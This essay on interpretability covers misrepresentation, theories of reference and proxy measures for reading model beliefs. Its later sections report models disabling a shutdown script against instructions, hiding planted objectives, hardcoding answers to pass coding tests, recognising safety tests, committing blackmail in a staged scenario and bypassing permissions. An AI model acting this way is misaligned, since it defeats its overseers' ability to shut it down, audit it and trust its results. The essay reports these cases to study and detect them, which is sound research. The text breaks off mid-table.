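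Bluffing games can be used to test a lie detector without labelling individual statements. Smith and colleagues suggest having two equally skilled models play a game in which lying sometimes helps a player win, and giving one of them a lie detector. Without the detector, each should win half the games, so if the model with it wins 60%, the detector has probably helped. They warn that the detector might be responding to some other feature of the game. In Werewolf, for example, players with a secret role have to mislead the rest, so a detector could help a model win by recognising the role, even if it couldn't recognise a lie.

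## What an internal representation refers to

A label such as "believes the bridge is closed" implies both that the model believes something and that the belief is about a certain bridge. Both claims need checking. Researchers usually name an internal state after whatever activates it, but this gives the state the wrong name if the network makes mistakes.

Suppose a team trains a sparse autoencoder on an image network and finds a feature that is active on pictures of horses and on many pictures of cows at night. It could be a horse detector that often fails in the dark, or an accurate detector of "horse or cow at night". Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because the second label joins two things with "or". The feature's response to a cow at night is a misrepresentation if the feature is about horses, but correct if it is about "horse or cow at night".

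### Scoring the two labels

The team tests the feature on 1,000 pictures, of which 400 show horses, 100 show cows at night and 500 show other things. It is active on 380 of the horses, 80 of the night cows and none of the rest. These invented figures give the two labels the following scores:

| | "Horse" | "Horse or night cow" |
|---|---|---|
| Feature active, label applies | 380 | 460 |
| Feature active, label doesn't apply | 80 | 0 |
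| Feature inactive, label applies | 20 | 40 |
| Precision | 380/460 ≈ 0.83 | 460/460 = 1.00 |
| Recall | 380/400 = 0.95 | 460/500 = 0.92 |
| F1 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Correlation between label and activity | 0.80 | 0.92 |

The broader label has slightly lower recall but higher F1 and correlation. A team that chooses labels by score would choose "horse or night cow" and conclude that the feature is never active when it shouldn't be. If the network was mistaking cows for horses, the team would have missed 80 mistakes. Taken to its limit, this method would choose the label "whatever makes this feature active", which scores 1.00 on every measure but doesn't explain what the feature represents.

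More examples could show what the French probe detects, but they would not help here. The team already has pictures that distinguish between the labels, and everyone agrees that the pictures show cows. They disagree about whether the feature's response to those pictures is a mistake.

The best-scoring label can still allow for occasional mistakes by the network. If the feature were active on only 30 of the night cows, the label "horse" would be wrong about 50 pictures (20 missed horses and 30 cows) and the broader label about 90 (20 missed horses and 70 missed cows). But someone could narrow the broader label to "horse or cow in very poor light", so that the feature was active on most of the cows the label covered. Any mistake the network makes reliably on a recognisable kind of picture can become part of the label in this way.

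### Information and function

Wentworth and Petersen (2025), in *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, argue that most interpretability research doesn't deal with this problem, because its methods mainly look for correlations. Their dialogue, between an AI alignment researcher and a philosopher, compares this research with an older project by philosophers who thought the mind is physical and wanted to work out, from the physical facts alone, what a collection of atoms is about.

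On the information-based theories that Petersen associates mainly with Fred Dretske, a state represents whatever it carries the right kind of information about. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces our uncertainty about another. It is measured in bits, and the toss of a fair coin gives one bit. In the example, the feature's activity carries 0.54 bits about whether the picture shows a horse, and 0.79 bits about whether it shows a horse or a night cow. So the simplest version of the theory also supports the broader label. Adding that the animal must cause the activity doesn't help, because the night cow causes it just as the horse does.

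Petersen gives two more cases. Researchers have reported brain cells that respond to pictures of the actress Halle Berry. If an impersonator also activated these cells, a theory based on information would imply that they stand for "Halle Berry or an impersonator". People can also think about Santa Claus, even though he doesn't exist, so nothing can carry information about him or be caused by him.

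Researchers can apply a theory of this kind using only evidence they already collect, namely a network's responses to many inputs and the effects of changing those inputs. But the theory provides no standard by which a response could be wrong. According to Wentworth, this could lead researchers to overlook the state they were looking for. A true horse representation might look polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things, when the network was mistaking other things for horses.

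Ruth Garrett Millikan's theory bases its standard on biological function. The heart's function is to pump blood, because pumping blood explains why ancestors with hearts survived. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but that isn't a function because the noise doesn't explain their survival. A stopped heart still has the function of pumping blood, but it is failing to perform it. Similarly, a state whose function is to respond to horses is malfunctioning when it responds to a cow.

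In a neural network, training takes the place of evolution. Wentworth concludes that researchers who accept this theory have to find out both what an activation does now and what training selected it for. He presents the theory as one way of tackling the problem, not necessarily the right one.

Two networks could acquire the same feature, which responds to horses and to cows at night, through different training. Suppose one network learned to sort photographs by species. Its training data included cows at night, labelled "cow", and it lost points whenever it called one a horse. Training kept the feature because it responded to horses and despite its response to cows, so the feature is a horse detector with a fault that training failed to remove. Suppose another network learned to warn drivers about large animals on the road. It earned points for responding to either animal, so the same feature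 is working properly when it responds to a cow. To tell these cases apart, researchers need the training data, the scoring rule and evidence about which responses caused training to keep the feature. They might get that evidence by retraining the network without any cows.

Past selection doesn't always give an answer. One reader of the dialogue asks about a case in which no cow had appeared at night before. Selection would never have counted against responding to such a cow, and the response to this one would have the same origin as the response to any new horse. The reader suggests using future selection instead. If a friend points out the horns and the observer stops making the mistake, the earlier response counts as a malfunction. Under this rule, whether a released model's state is in error today would, strangely, depend on whether the developer trains the model again tomorrow.

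Another objection is that training may not select individual components for anything, since it rewards the output of the whole network. A network could recognise objects perfectly even if each component responded to an odd mixture, such as horses, cows at night, submarines and the back legs of tarantulas, as long as it had enough components in the right arrangement. So perhaps no single component has the function of detecting horses.

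Language models raise the same difficulty for reference as they do in Hofweber and colleagues' argument about belief. Petersen points out that a model that writes that the earth is flat may be doing well by the standard of predicting text.

### Predictions, faulty tools and looser labels

Several readers rejected the idea that error depends on history. One argues that error shows in the predictions a state supports. For example, someone who takes a cow for a horse at night has expectations about what a torch would reveal. If she thinks brown fur and black-and-white patches are equally likely, "horse or cow at night" may accurately describe what she had in mind. But if she confidently expects a horse, she is wrong, and we can establish that without knowing anything about her ancestors.

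Wentworth imagines a network that restores noisy pictures and restores a cow at night as a horse. The team in the example could apply this test to such a network by hiding each animal's head and having the network fill it in. Suppose the feature stays active on the same 460 pictures, 380 of which show horses. With no other information, the network should give a horse's head a probability of about 83%. If it does, the broader label fits, but if it gives 99%, even for the cows, the feature is working like a horse detector that makes mistakes. The team would also have to suppress the feature and check that the predictions change, because other states might be responsible for them.

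This test works for pictures because anyone can compare the predicted head with the real one, but a language model predicts text. Another reader observes that someone who thinks Santa Claus is green and hates fun will make bad predictions about what other people say. So the idea of Santa can be about a piece of culture, which does exist. Wentworth replies that this reader's general approach is close to his own. But by the same reasoning, all of a language model's states might be about what people write. "The bridge is closed" and "people write that the bridge is closed" support many of the same predictions about text, much as truth and common belief match for most of the statements in a test of truth probes.

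The error may also come from the tool. If a cat feature responds to raccoons, the network's own cat detector might respond to them too, or the response might come from how researchers trained the sparse autoencoder. A reader of the dialogue calls this second possibility mismeasurement, to distinguish it from misrepresentation by the network. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) raises a similar concern that a sparse approximation of part of a network may produce the same output by a different mechanism, just as different sorting algorithms put a list into the same order. In one actual case, researchers studying the small language model Gemma 2 2B could not find a set of 26 sparse autoencoder features that controlled the model's spelling, and they attributed this to measurement error in the autoencoder.

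Suppose the image network gives "horse" as its final answer for only 4 of the 80 night cows on which the feature is active. The autoencoder may have merged two states that the network represents separately. Alternatively, the network's horse detector may respond to night cows at one layer and later layers may correct the error, in which case the network as a whole may not mistake cows for horses. The team could train five autoencoders from different random starting points. If only one produces a horse feature that responds to night cows, the autoencoder is probably at fault. If all five do, they may still share a bias, so the team should also train a probe on the original activations and intervene on them directly.

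Other readers think that looking for a single correct label is misguided. One says that the labels in such examples are too narrow because they name only physical things, and that "looks like a horse" might fit every picture that activates the feature. Another argues that most representations contain both correct and mistaken elements. Someone who takes a cow at night for a horse is wrong about the species, but right that an animal is there and that other people would also take it for a horse. On this view, a state is about whatever it matches well enough, provided that an optimisation process produced the match. This condition rules out coincidences, such as a crime novel that happens to describe a real murder. Another reply is that interpretability researchers need to describe what a network does, and that several sets of labels may do this equally well.

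This last reply works if the aim is only to predict the network's behaviour, but it is less helpful to a developer who wants to know whether a model is mistaken about its situation. Suppose a state is active on coding tests and on a few customers' requests that resemble them. The model has misjudged those customers if the state is about being tested, but has made no mistake if it is about a style of problem. A developer who chose the label by its score would pick one that also covers the customers' requests, and so would never find that the model had misjudged anyone.

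### Whether a model's words refer

Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that what a word refers to depends largely on its history and on the community that uses it, and much less on what the speaker believes. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, illustrate this with a student, Luke, whose only information about the mathematician Peano comes from a sentence stating that he proved arithmetic incomplete. It was actually Gödel who proved this. When Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano, because his use of the name goes back through other speakers to Peano, even though his one substantive belief fits Gödel.

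Communities matter because speakers defer to experts. In one of Putnam's examples, a speaker can't tell elms from beeches. If he points at an elm and says "This is a beech", his statement is false, because his word "beech" refers to the trees that experts call beeches. On this theory, the evidence for what a word refers to is a record of where it came from and whose usage the speaker follows. Testing what the speaker knows could mislead, since Luke's answers would point to Gödel.

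Mandelkern and Linzen use the theory to answer a common argument that language models' words can't refer because models receive only strings of symbols, and symbols alone don't determine what they stand for. They reply that the strings in the training data have histories connecting them to things in the world, and that these histories can fix reference even if the model has no access to them. If ants happened to trace the sentence about Peano in the sand, it would refer to nobody, because nothing connects their pattern to Peano. They don't claim to have proved that a model's words refer. They think this depends on whether the model belongs to a community of speakers in the right way, which may require at least an implicit intention to use words as others do.

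*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) shows how a model's words could refer even if the model has no intentions. If a page from a biography of Shakespeare blows into a faulty photocopier, his name still refers to him in the copies. A model's words could similarly inherit their reference from the training data. But a sentence needs more than meaningful words. A program that picks words at random might produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564" by luck, and Lederman and Mahowald judge that the sentence would mean nothing, although each of its words would mean something. Language models differ from this program because they produce intelligible text as a result of training on intelligible text, and would produce gibberish if trained on gibberish.

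New names are harder to explain, because on the standard theory, introducing a name requires an intention to use it for someone. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for that person and give some facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name apparently refers to Robespierre, but if GPT-4 did the task properly, nobody in its training data had used the name for him. Lederman and Mahowald find problems with relying on the intentions of the people who gave feedback during training, built the model, wrote the prompt or read the answer. For example, the name would still seem to refer to Robespierre if a random process had generated the prompt. The simplest solution is that the model itself has intentions, which interpretationists can accept if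 that hypothesis explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald treat the case as some evidence that the model has intentions.

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) take the opposite view. They argue that words have meanings only if the speaker has certain intentions, and that language models don't have them. In one example, Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and assumes she means that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that what she said is false, because she meant the animal. They extend the argument to all words, since they think any string of letters could belong to many possible languages and only the speaker's intentions determine which one is in use. They accept that people can borrow a meaning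 from someone else, as Sita would if she repeated a remark about a bat without knowing which kind the speaker meant. But they think such uses of ambiguous words are rare.

Mandelkern and Linzen had already considered ambiguity in the sentence "Kim won't eat the kiwi." The surrounding text can show whether "kiwi" means the fruit or the bird, and so can the model's activations. Tests on BERT, an earlier language model, found that its activations for an ambiguous word cluster by sense. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that the clusters help us choose an interpretation but don't give the model an intention.

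### From words to activations

A model's words may refer to things even if its internal states don't. A photocopied biography refers to Shakespeare, but nothing inside the photocopier represents him. Conversely, an image network might represent horses without producing any words. Researchers therefore can't conclude that an activation is about Peano just because the model goes on to write "Peano".

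An activation verbaliser can cause the same confusion. Suppose a model has learned the false claim that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete, and a verbaliser describes one of its activations as "the logician Peano". The name in that description refers to Peano if it has the right causal history. But the activation might carry no more information than "the person who proved arithmetic incomplete", which fits Gödel. The verbaliser could then be wrong under a theory of reference based on information, but right under one based on causal history if the activation inherits its reference from the name in the training data.

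Some activations may represent things that no human word describes. In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever imagine a community where lifespans are falling and nobody knows why. An AI system searches medical records, weather patterns, traffic data and crime reports, and finds a factor that links some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent high-pressure system. The factor might be a new disease, or it might fit none of our categories. Cappelen and Dever call such contents alien. They add that a system could use English sentences to express contents of its own, and that what determines the content of its states might differ from what determines the content of ours.

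They suggest that researchers dealing with alien content could either look for a human concept that is similar enough or plays a similar role, or learn to use the new concept themselves. Learning the concept takes more than defining a word for it. Someone could define "gloobish" as "has the feature that the AI system picks out when its red light flashes", but this would provide no more understanding than the label "whatever makes this feature active".

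Cappelen and Dever also recognise that without some restriction, anything could have content. Someone might claim that a pet rock says it is snowing, because that is what quartz crystals in a certain position mean for rocks. To avoid such claims, they ask what contents are for. In people, contents help to explain and assess actions and changes of mind. If a system that guides the economy has states that play a similar role in its behaviour, we have a reason to attribute content to them, even if that content is strange to us.

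Test scores are harder to interpret when a network may use categories that don't match any English word. Suppose the best English label for a feature has an F1 of 0.88. The same score could result from the tool measuring the network's state badly, the network making mistakes, or the network's category having no English equivalent.

### Designing a benchmark for reference

A benchmark for reference needs cases where the rival labels come apart, such as the night cows, and a reason for treating one label as correct. It also needs a known vehicle (the state that does the representing), so that the team can distinguish the tool's mistakes from the network's. Planting the state in the network can provide the vehicle. Choosing the correct label requires a theory of content, and different designs presuppose different theories:

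| Design | How the team chooses the correct label | What the design presupposes |
|---|---|---|
| Test the network on many kinds of picture | Find the label that best predicts when the state is active | Content depends on information |
| Reward a small network for an imperfect detector | Work out which responses made the detector worth having | Content depends on selected function |
| Have the network fill in hidden parts of pictures | Find the label that matches its predictions when the state is active | Content depends on the predictions a state supports |
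| Compare two networks that learned separately | Find states that match across the networks | Content is whatever different minds can share |
| Train a language model on false statements about a named person | Trace the name back to the person the writers meant | Content depends on causal history |

The imperfect detectors come from a reader of Wentworth and Petersen's dialogue, who suggests giving small networks a noisy signal and a reward that favours either catching every case or avoiding false alarms. Suppose a network has to open a gate for horses and keep it shut for cows. At night it receives only outlines that it can't tell apart, of which 20% are horses and 80% are cows. It loses 10 points for keeping the gate shut for a horse and 1 point for opening it for a cow. Opening for every outline loses an average of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 points, while staying shut loses 0.2 × 10 = 2 points. Training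 should therefore produce a state that is active on every outline.

At night, four out of five of the state's responses are to cows, so a label chosen by its score would include cows. On Millikan's theory, the state is about horses, because only the horses made the response useful. The team set the penalties, so it can work out this answer without the tool it is testing. The team also has to confirm that training produced a separate state for horses, since a small network might solve the task without one.

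Someone who rejects Millikan's theory could say that the state correctly represents "there is a worthwhile chance of a horse", and so is never in error. One way to test the two interpretations is to have the network also predict what daylight will show. It should give a horse a probability of 20% if its state represents only a chance of one, and a much higher probability if the state represents a horse. This resembles the difference between planning an ambulance's route as if a bridge were closed and believing that it is closed. But the test assumes that predictions determine content. If the result conflicted with the content inferred from the reward, the team would have to decide which theory to follow.

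Comparing networks avoids the question of what a state refers to in the world. *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* identifies the meaning of a word with mental content that matches across people who understand one another. In its simplest example, a program sorted about 150 iris flowers into groups using four measurements, and did so twice. The labels contained about 1.57 bits of information, and knowing a flower's label in one run left only 0.22 bits of uncertainty about its label in the other. A theorem guarantees such a match if the two runs make the same predictions about new flowers, the measurements are independent of one another within each group, and a flower's group can be recovered even when any one measurement is left out.

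A team could apply the same test to a person's categories and a network's. But a person and two networks trained on similar photographs might all group cows seen at night with horses. Their agreement would show that they share a category, but not whether they are making the same mistake.

For the design based on names, the team might write documents about an invented explorer, Ada Brandt, in which every description of her is true of another explorer, Marta Holm. The full documents explain who the writers meant, for instance by describing how they confused the two women's papers, but the team leaves that explanation out of the training data. A tool that works from descriptions would report that the model's state for "Brandt" is about Holm, whereas on the causal theory the name refers to Brandt. The team must then also assume that the model's internal state refers to the same person as the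 name.

A tool that uses only activations can't pass every test of this kind. Mandelkern and Linzen retell Putnam's thought experiment about Twin Earth, which has a liquid that looks and behaves exactly like water but consists of a different chemical, XYZ. Before people on the two planets discovered chemistry, they could write exactly the same texts. If a team on each planet trained a model on those texts, with the same settings and random numbers, the two models would have identical weights. On the causal theory, "water" would refer to H₂O in one model's output and to XYZ in the other's, and so would any internal states that inherit their reference from the word. The tool would give the same answer for both models and be wrong about at least one. To get both right, it would need information about which planet each model's training data came from.

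## Proxy measures: prediction and usefulness

A developer on Earth or Twin Earth might not care whether a model's "water" refers to H₂O or XYZ. She wants a tool that helps her predict what the model will do or correct its faults, and she can measure whether it helps. Cronbach and Meehl allowed for the same attitude in an employer who only wants to predict job performance. A measurable result that researchers use in place of the target property is called a proxy measure.

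### The pragmatic position

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) argues for testing interpretability research in this way. The team behind it spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged them by how accurately they rebuilt activations from a small number of features. The scores improved, but the team couldn't say what a smaller error would let anyone do. It learned more from practical tests. For example, the researchers had expected classifiers built on a few sparse autoencoder features to cope better with new kinds of data, but this was mostly false.

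The team now recommends choosing a goal, such as detecting deception in future models, and then a proxy task on today's models that tracks progress towards it. A proxy task is good enough if success would convince the researchers that they were closer to the goal. The team also recommends trying the simplest methods first, including prompting and reading the model's written reasoning, and developing new ones only when those fail.

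In one of the team's own investigations, Gemini 2.5 Pro worked through maths problems after being warned that it would shut down when it asked for the next one. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the instructions asked it to allow the shutdown. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction came first, although its behaviour looked like a wish to keep running. When the researchers stated that shutting down took priority, it always complied. On almost any account of wishing, a strong wish to survive should have persisted after that clarification, so the experiment is informative without a definition of a wish.

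In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, an earlier dialogue between researchers, one participant wants people who apply interpretability to a practical problem to compare it seriously with other methods, and to ask, for instance, whether they could have learned the same facts by simply trying things out on the model. Another thinks research can be worth pursuing when it seems promising, even if nobody can yet say exactly what it is for.

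The participants also argue about a common internal measure, the share of a model's performance that an explanation accounts for. Researchers replace part of the model with the computation their explanation describes, then measure how much of the model's ability to predict text remains. The sceptic roughly estimates that an explanation covering less than 98% of GPT-4's performance would leave a model no better than GPT-3.5, because basic features of language account for most of the score. An explanation could therefore cover 90% and leave out everything that makes the larger model dangerous. The other participant finds this compelling, but suggests that the important differences between the two models are concentrated in a few places rather than spread evenly.

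A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that people can hardly ever foresee how the most important discoveries will be used, and imagines Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world. This is a good reason not to choose research only by its expected benefits. It is a weaker objection to testing the results, since people could check the predictions of Newton's mechanics without knowing its uses. The Google DeepMind team accepts successful prediction of this kind as a proxy task.

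A more serious worry is that a tool can do well on a proxy without meeting the goal the proxy stands for. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a generally favourable review, warns that this becomes more likely the more researchers optimise for the proxy. Google DeepMind's own example is a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now", and so misses strategic deception even if it scores well on a benchmark.

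### Predicting the effect of an edit

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether interpretability tools help predict how a model's behaviour will change when someone edits its prompt. They built CHIVE, a system that finds odd behaviour in a model's responses and runs experiments to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B explained a script containing the function randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, when the function actually returns values from 2 to 11. When CHIVE renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses, so the original names had evidently caused the error.

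The system produces test questions in four steps:

1. Sample 30 responses from the model to each of 4,714 prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots.
2. Have Claude Opus 4.6 read the responses, pick out unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30% of the time, and write a yes-or-no question that detects it.
3. Let an agent edit the prompt in 10 to 15 ways. After each edit, take 30 new responses and measure how often the behaviour occurs.
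4. Turn some of the edits into claims that the edit changes the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. Mark a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and leave out anything in between.

A predictor then reads one conversation and one claim, and estimates the probability that the claim is true. The right answers come from counting responses, so they don't require a theory of belief. Karvonen and colleagues removed claims whose causes were vague, whose edits changed several things at once, or whose effects they couldn't reproduce. This left 1,294 claims about Gemma.

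The baseline predictor saw only the transcript. The others could also make up to five calls to one interpretability tool. The tools could read Gemma's activations but not change them, because changing them would come close to running the experiment. These are the AUROCs for three different models in the role of predictor:

| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
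|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on the transcript alone, and two of them made Gemini significantly worse. Karvonen and colleagues got the same result when the model under study was Qwen3-8B and when they varied the number of tool calls. They also used another model to optimise each tool's prompts and settings overnight, which didn't help either.

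The predictors did take the tools into account. With the natural-language autoencoder, Claude changed its verdict on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, usually to a prediction that the edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones.

In one success, Gemma had recommended a model called MiniLM for a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. Claude estimated the probability that Gemma would change its recommendation if reminded that the chatbot must reply in natural language. Nothing in the autoencoder's descriptions suggested that Gemma was distinguishing models that can generate text from those that can't, so Claude correctly lowered its estimate from 0.50 to 0.25.

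In one failure, a user asked about streamers' goals on the video site Twitch without naming a channel, and Gemma filled in "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated function in the prompt. The descriptions were full of phrases about famous streamers, and xqc is one, so Claude wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but hardly ever stated that one caused the other. A judge model found such a statement for only 3 of 479 true claims. It found weaker supporting clues for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. These clues alone predicted which claims were true with an AUROC of 0.60, but adding them to the transcript-only prediction raised its AUROC by just 0.001, because most of the information in them was already in the transcript.

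These results don't show how much room there was for improvement, because some effects may be impossible to predict without running the experiment. The results also depend on how the cases were selected. CHIVE looks for behaviour with a clear cause that can be removed by editing the prompt, so the cause is nearly always in the transcript and available to the baseline. Some of the behaviour may also involve little that a tool could read. A commenter on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a forum post about the study, discusses a case in which the order of a list determined which television programme the model chose. The commenter suggests that lists in the training data may usually start with the best programme, so the model could simply have learned to pick the first item.

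### Finding what someone has planted

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden fault, and investigators try to find it without being told what it is. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), for example, three of four human teams discovered that a model had a hidden aim of exploiting how it was scored in training. Because people can't replay a game once they know the answer, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 as the investigator.

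They trained Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy. They implanted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing it, and then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. This produced 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. The agent questions a model and names ten behaviours that it might be hiding. It succeeds if another model judges that any of the ten is right. These are some of the average success rates, with 16 attempts per model for each set of tools:

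| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with a helper model writing the inputs | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message, with a helper model writing the inputs | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's reply, with a helper model writing the inputs | 51.6% |
| Reports from Petri, an automatic auditing tool | 30.9% |
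| Pushing the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best methods don't use the model's activations. Five tools that do use them raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models in which Sheshadri and colleagues had implanted the behaviour with documents and used the weaker training against confession. With the stronger training, these tools lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 points.

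One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when it discussed specific laws. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts with ordinary chat, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, 14 with an activation oracle, and 15 when a helper model supplied the first words of the model's replies. Comparing the sparse autoencoder only with ordinary chat would make it look very useful.

A low score may also be the investigating agent's fault. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected answers into its code. The sparse autoencoder revealed features about the input and output formats of programming problems, a strong clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and never found the cheating. The scoring rule is also lenient. An agent can succeed even if nine of its ten suggestions are wrong, and in a real audit nobody could say which one was right.

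The way researchers plant a quirk in a model strongly affects how easy it is to find. For *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues trained small models to hold false beliefs about baking cakes, to prefer Italian food or to bring up submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then trained new models to imitate the original models' answers. An investigator using an activation oracle identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average in the original models but only 16.3% in the imitators. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the unnatural style of the original training data may leave traces that the imitators don't pick up.

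Suppose two models give the same false advice about cakes equally often, and a tool finds the corresponding belief only in the model trained on documents written to implant it. A dispositionalist would probably say that both models have the belief, so the tool has missed one. A representationalist could say that the tool is right and the other model gives the advice without believing it. Either way, a developer can't assume from the tool's success with an implanted belief that it would find one a model had picked up in ordinary training. The oracles in this experiment also read the difference between each trained model's activations and the original model's, an advantage that auditors often lack.

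In the dialogue about usefulness, one participant doubts that any test using a planted fault can be fair. A fault planted by a simple method may be much easier to find than a natural one, but people who can use any method can train the model to defeat a particular tool, even one that would have worked on a natural fault. Testing many training methods, as Szablewski and colleagues recommend, doesn't remove this problem, but it shows how much a tool's score depends on the method.

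Karvonen and colleagues give another reason why the tools did better in some auditing games than on natural behaviour. A planted fault often shows up as content unrelated to the prompt. In an earlier experiment with a model trained to keep a word secret, investigators could find the word by looking for concepts that were active in the model but absent from the conversation. This strategy fails when an ordinary feature of the prompt causes the behaviour.

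### Steering and detection against simple methods

Researchers can also use a tool for a practical job and compare it with the simplest method that might work. In an example from Anthropic cited by Google DeepMind, Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved badly 0% of the time in existing safety tests, apparently because it recognised the tests and chose the most ethical action. A team led by Jack Lindsey reduced this recognition by subtracting a direction associated with being tested from the model's activations, and the rate of bad behaviour rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better, despite years of work on finding cleaner directions for concepts.

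The DeepMind team concludes that sparse autoencoders are good for discovering things nobody was looking for, such as features that distinguish the people and places a model knows facts about from those it doesn't. When researchers already know what they want to study, they usually do better by building a dataset for it. In a similar exchange in the dialogue, one participant imagines asking a model an innocent question and seeing the neurons for murder and deception activate. Another replies that a probe trained to detect murder and deception would work better and wouldn't require anyone to interpret individual neurons.

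Neither comparison shows what the better method detects or changes. We would expect the rise to 8% if the steering made Sonnet less confident that it was in a test, but we might also see it if the steering only made the model less careful. The DeepMind team calls this a core difficulty. Lindsey's team found that many directions stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it more willing to commit blackmail in a staged scenario. Whether those directions count as successes depends on whether a researcher judges them by what the model said or by what it did.

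Researchers also cannot solve the problem by choosing whichever direction produces the most bad behaviour, because this criterion would favour a direction that damaged the model's moral restraint. The DeepMind team recommends checking that the steering suppresses awareness of tests, without optimising for the behaviour it is supposed to reveal. Researchers could also steer the model in the same direction in situations where it has no reason to suspect a test. If its behaviour worsened just as much there, the direction would be affecting something other than a belief about being tested.

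Proxies based on detection also depend on correct labels. Researchers need labelled cases to compare a probe for deception with a simpler detector, and incorrect labels can make the worse detector score higher, as in the example with 100 mislabelled replies. Measuring usefulness avoids this problem only when people can observe the result without deciding what the model believes. For example, they can check whether a piece of code contains a security flaw.

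### How far a proxy can be from belief

A correct reading of a model's beliefs may add nothing to a prediction. If a route planner writes that it is avoiding Mill Bridge because the council has closed it, a tool that reports the same belief gives the predictor no new information. Suppose a team asks 200 questions about how edits to the prompt would change the planner's routes. The predictor answers 180 correctly from the transcript, has to guess on the other 20, and gets 10 of those right, for a total of 190, or 95%. If a perfect belief reader raised the 10 to 18, the total would be 198, or 99%. Overall accuracy would rise by four points, but accuracy on the 20 questions the transcript didn't settle would rise from 50% to 90%, so the team should report those questions separately.

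A tool can also improve predictions without reading beliefs. The cautious planner doubts the rumour but routes the ambulance as if the bridge were closed, so a tool that reads this assumption will predict the route better than one that reads the belief. A team that chose the better predictor might then report that the planner believes the rumour.

Another experiment by Karvonen and colleagues shows that good predictions don't require access to a model's internal states. They trained Qwen3-8B to predict how edits would change its own behaviour, and trained Llama 3.1 8B on the same examples about Qwen. Llama predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did. Training both models on examples about Llama gave a similar result. Both models had evidently learned general patterns that an outside observer can learn too.

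How strongly predictive success supports a belief reader depends on the theory of belief. For an interpretationist, predicting behaviour well across many situations is close to identifying beliefs correctly, provided that the tool's description does better than a simpler one. A representationalist thinks that a tool could predict perfectly and still be wrong about every internal state. Researchers who defend a belief reader by its predictions are therefore relying on something like interpretationism, even if they meant to avoid theories of belief.

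But claims about belief often imply predictions. Karvonen and colleagues discuss statements from system cards, Anthropic's reports on its models, including one that a model "viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". This is reassuring only if it implies that the model would not have bypassed its permissions had it thought doing so was illegitimate. The tools didn't help predict the effects of edits, so we have little reason to trust them on this prediction without an experiment. A reading could still be correct about what the model believed, but auditors often take such readings after the model has acted, when the activations may represent what it has already done rather than what it intended.

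Most case studies in system cards lack a comparison with someone who has read only the transcript, so it is hard to tell how much the tool contributed. Such comparisons matter even when researchers use a tool only to suggest explanations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published four cases in which natural-language autoencoders helped to explain odd behaviour. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. Karvonen and colleagues described each behaviour to two older Claude models, whose training data ended before the cases appeared, and asked for five possible causes. In every case, each model named the published cause among its first three guesses at least 60% of the time. The descriptions did not mention the causes, but their writers knew the causes and might have hinted at them by accident.

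### Designing a more informative proxy

A proxy says more about belief when the text can't settle the answer and when tools that read different states should give different results. The experiments with implanted claims suggest one design. A team makes two copies of a model and trains both on invented documents about baking. The documents for one copy give the temperature for cakes as 450°F, and those for the other give the usual 350°F. The team then tells both copies in their instructions that 450°F is correct, and keeps only conversations in which they give identical answers. Finally, another model argues that the right temperature is 350°F. If the copies behave as models with implanted claims usually do, the results should look roughly like this:

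| Temperature in the training documents | Answer before the argument | Answer after the argument | Reading for "450°F" if the tool detects a lasting belief | Reading for "450°F" if the tool detects what the model is treating as true now |
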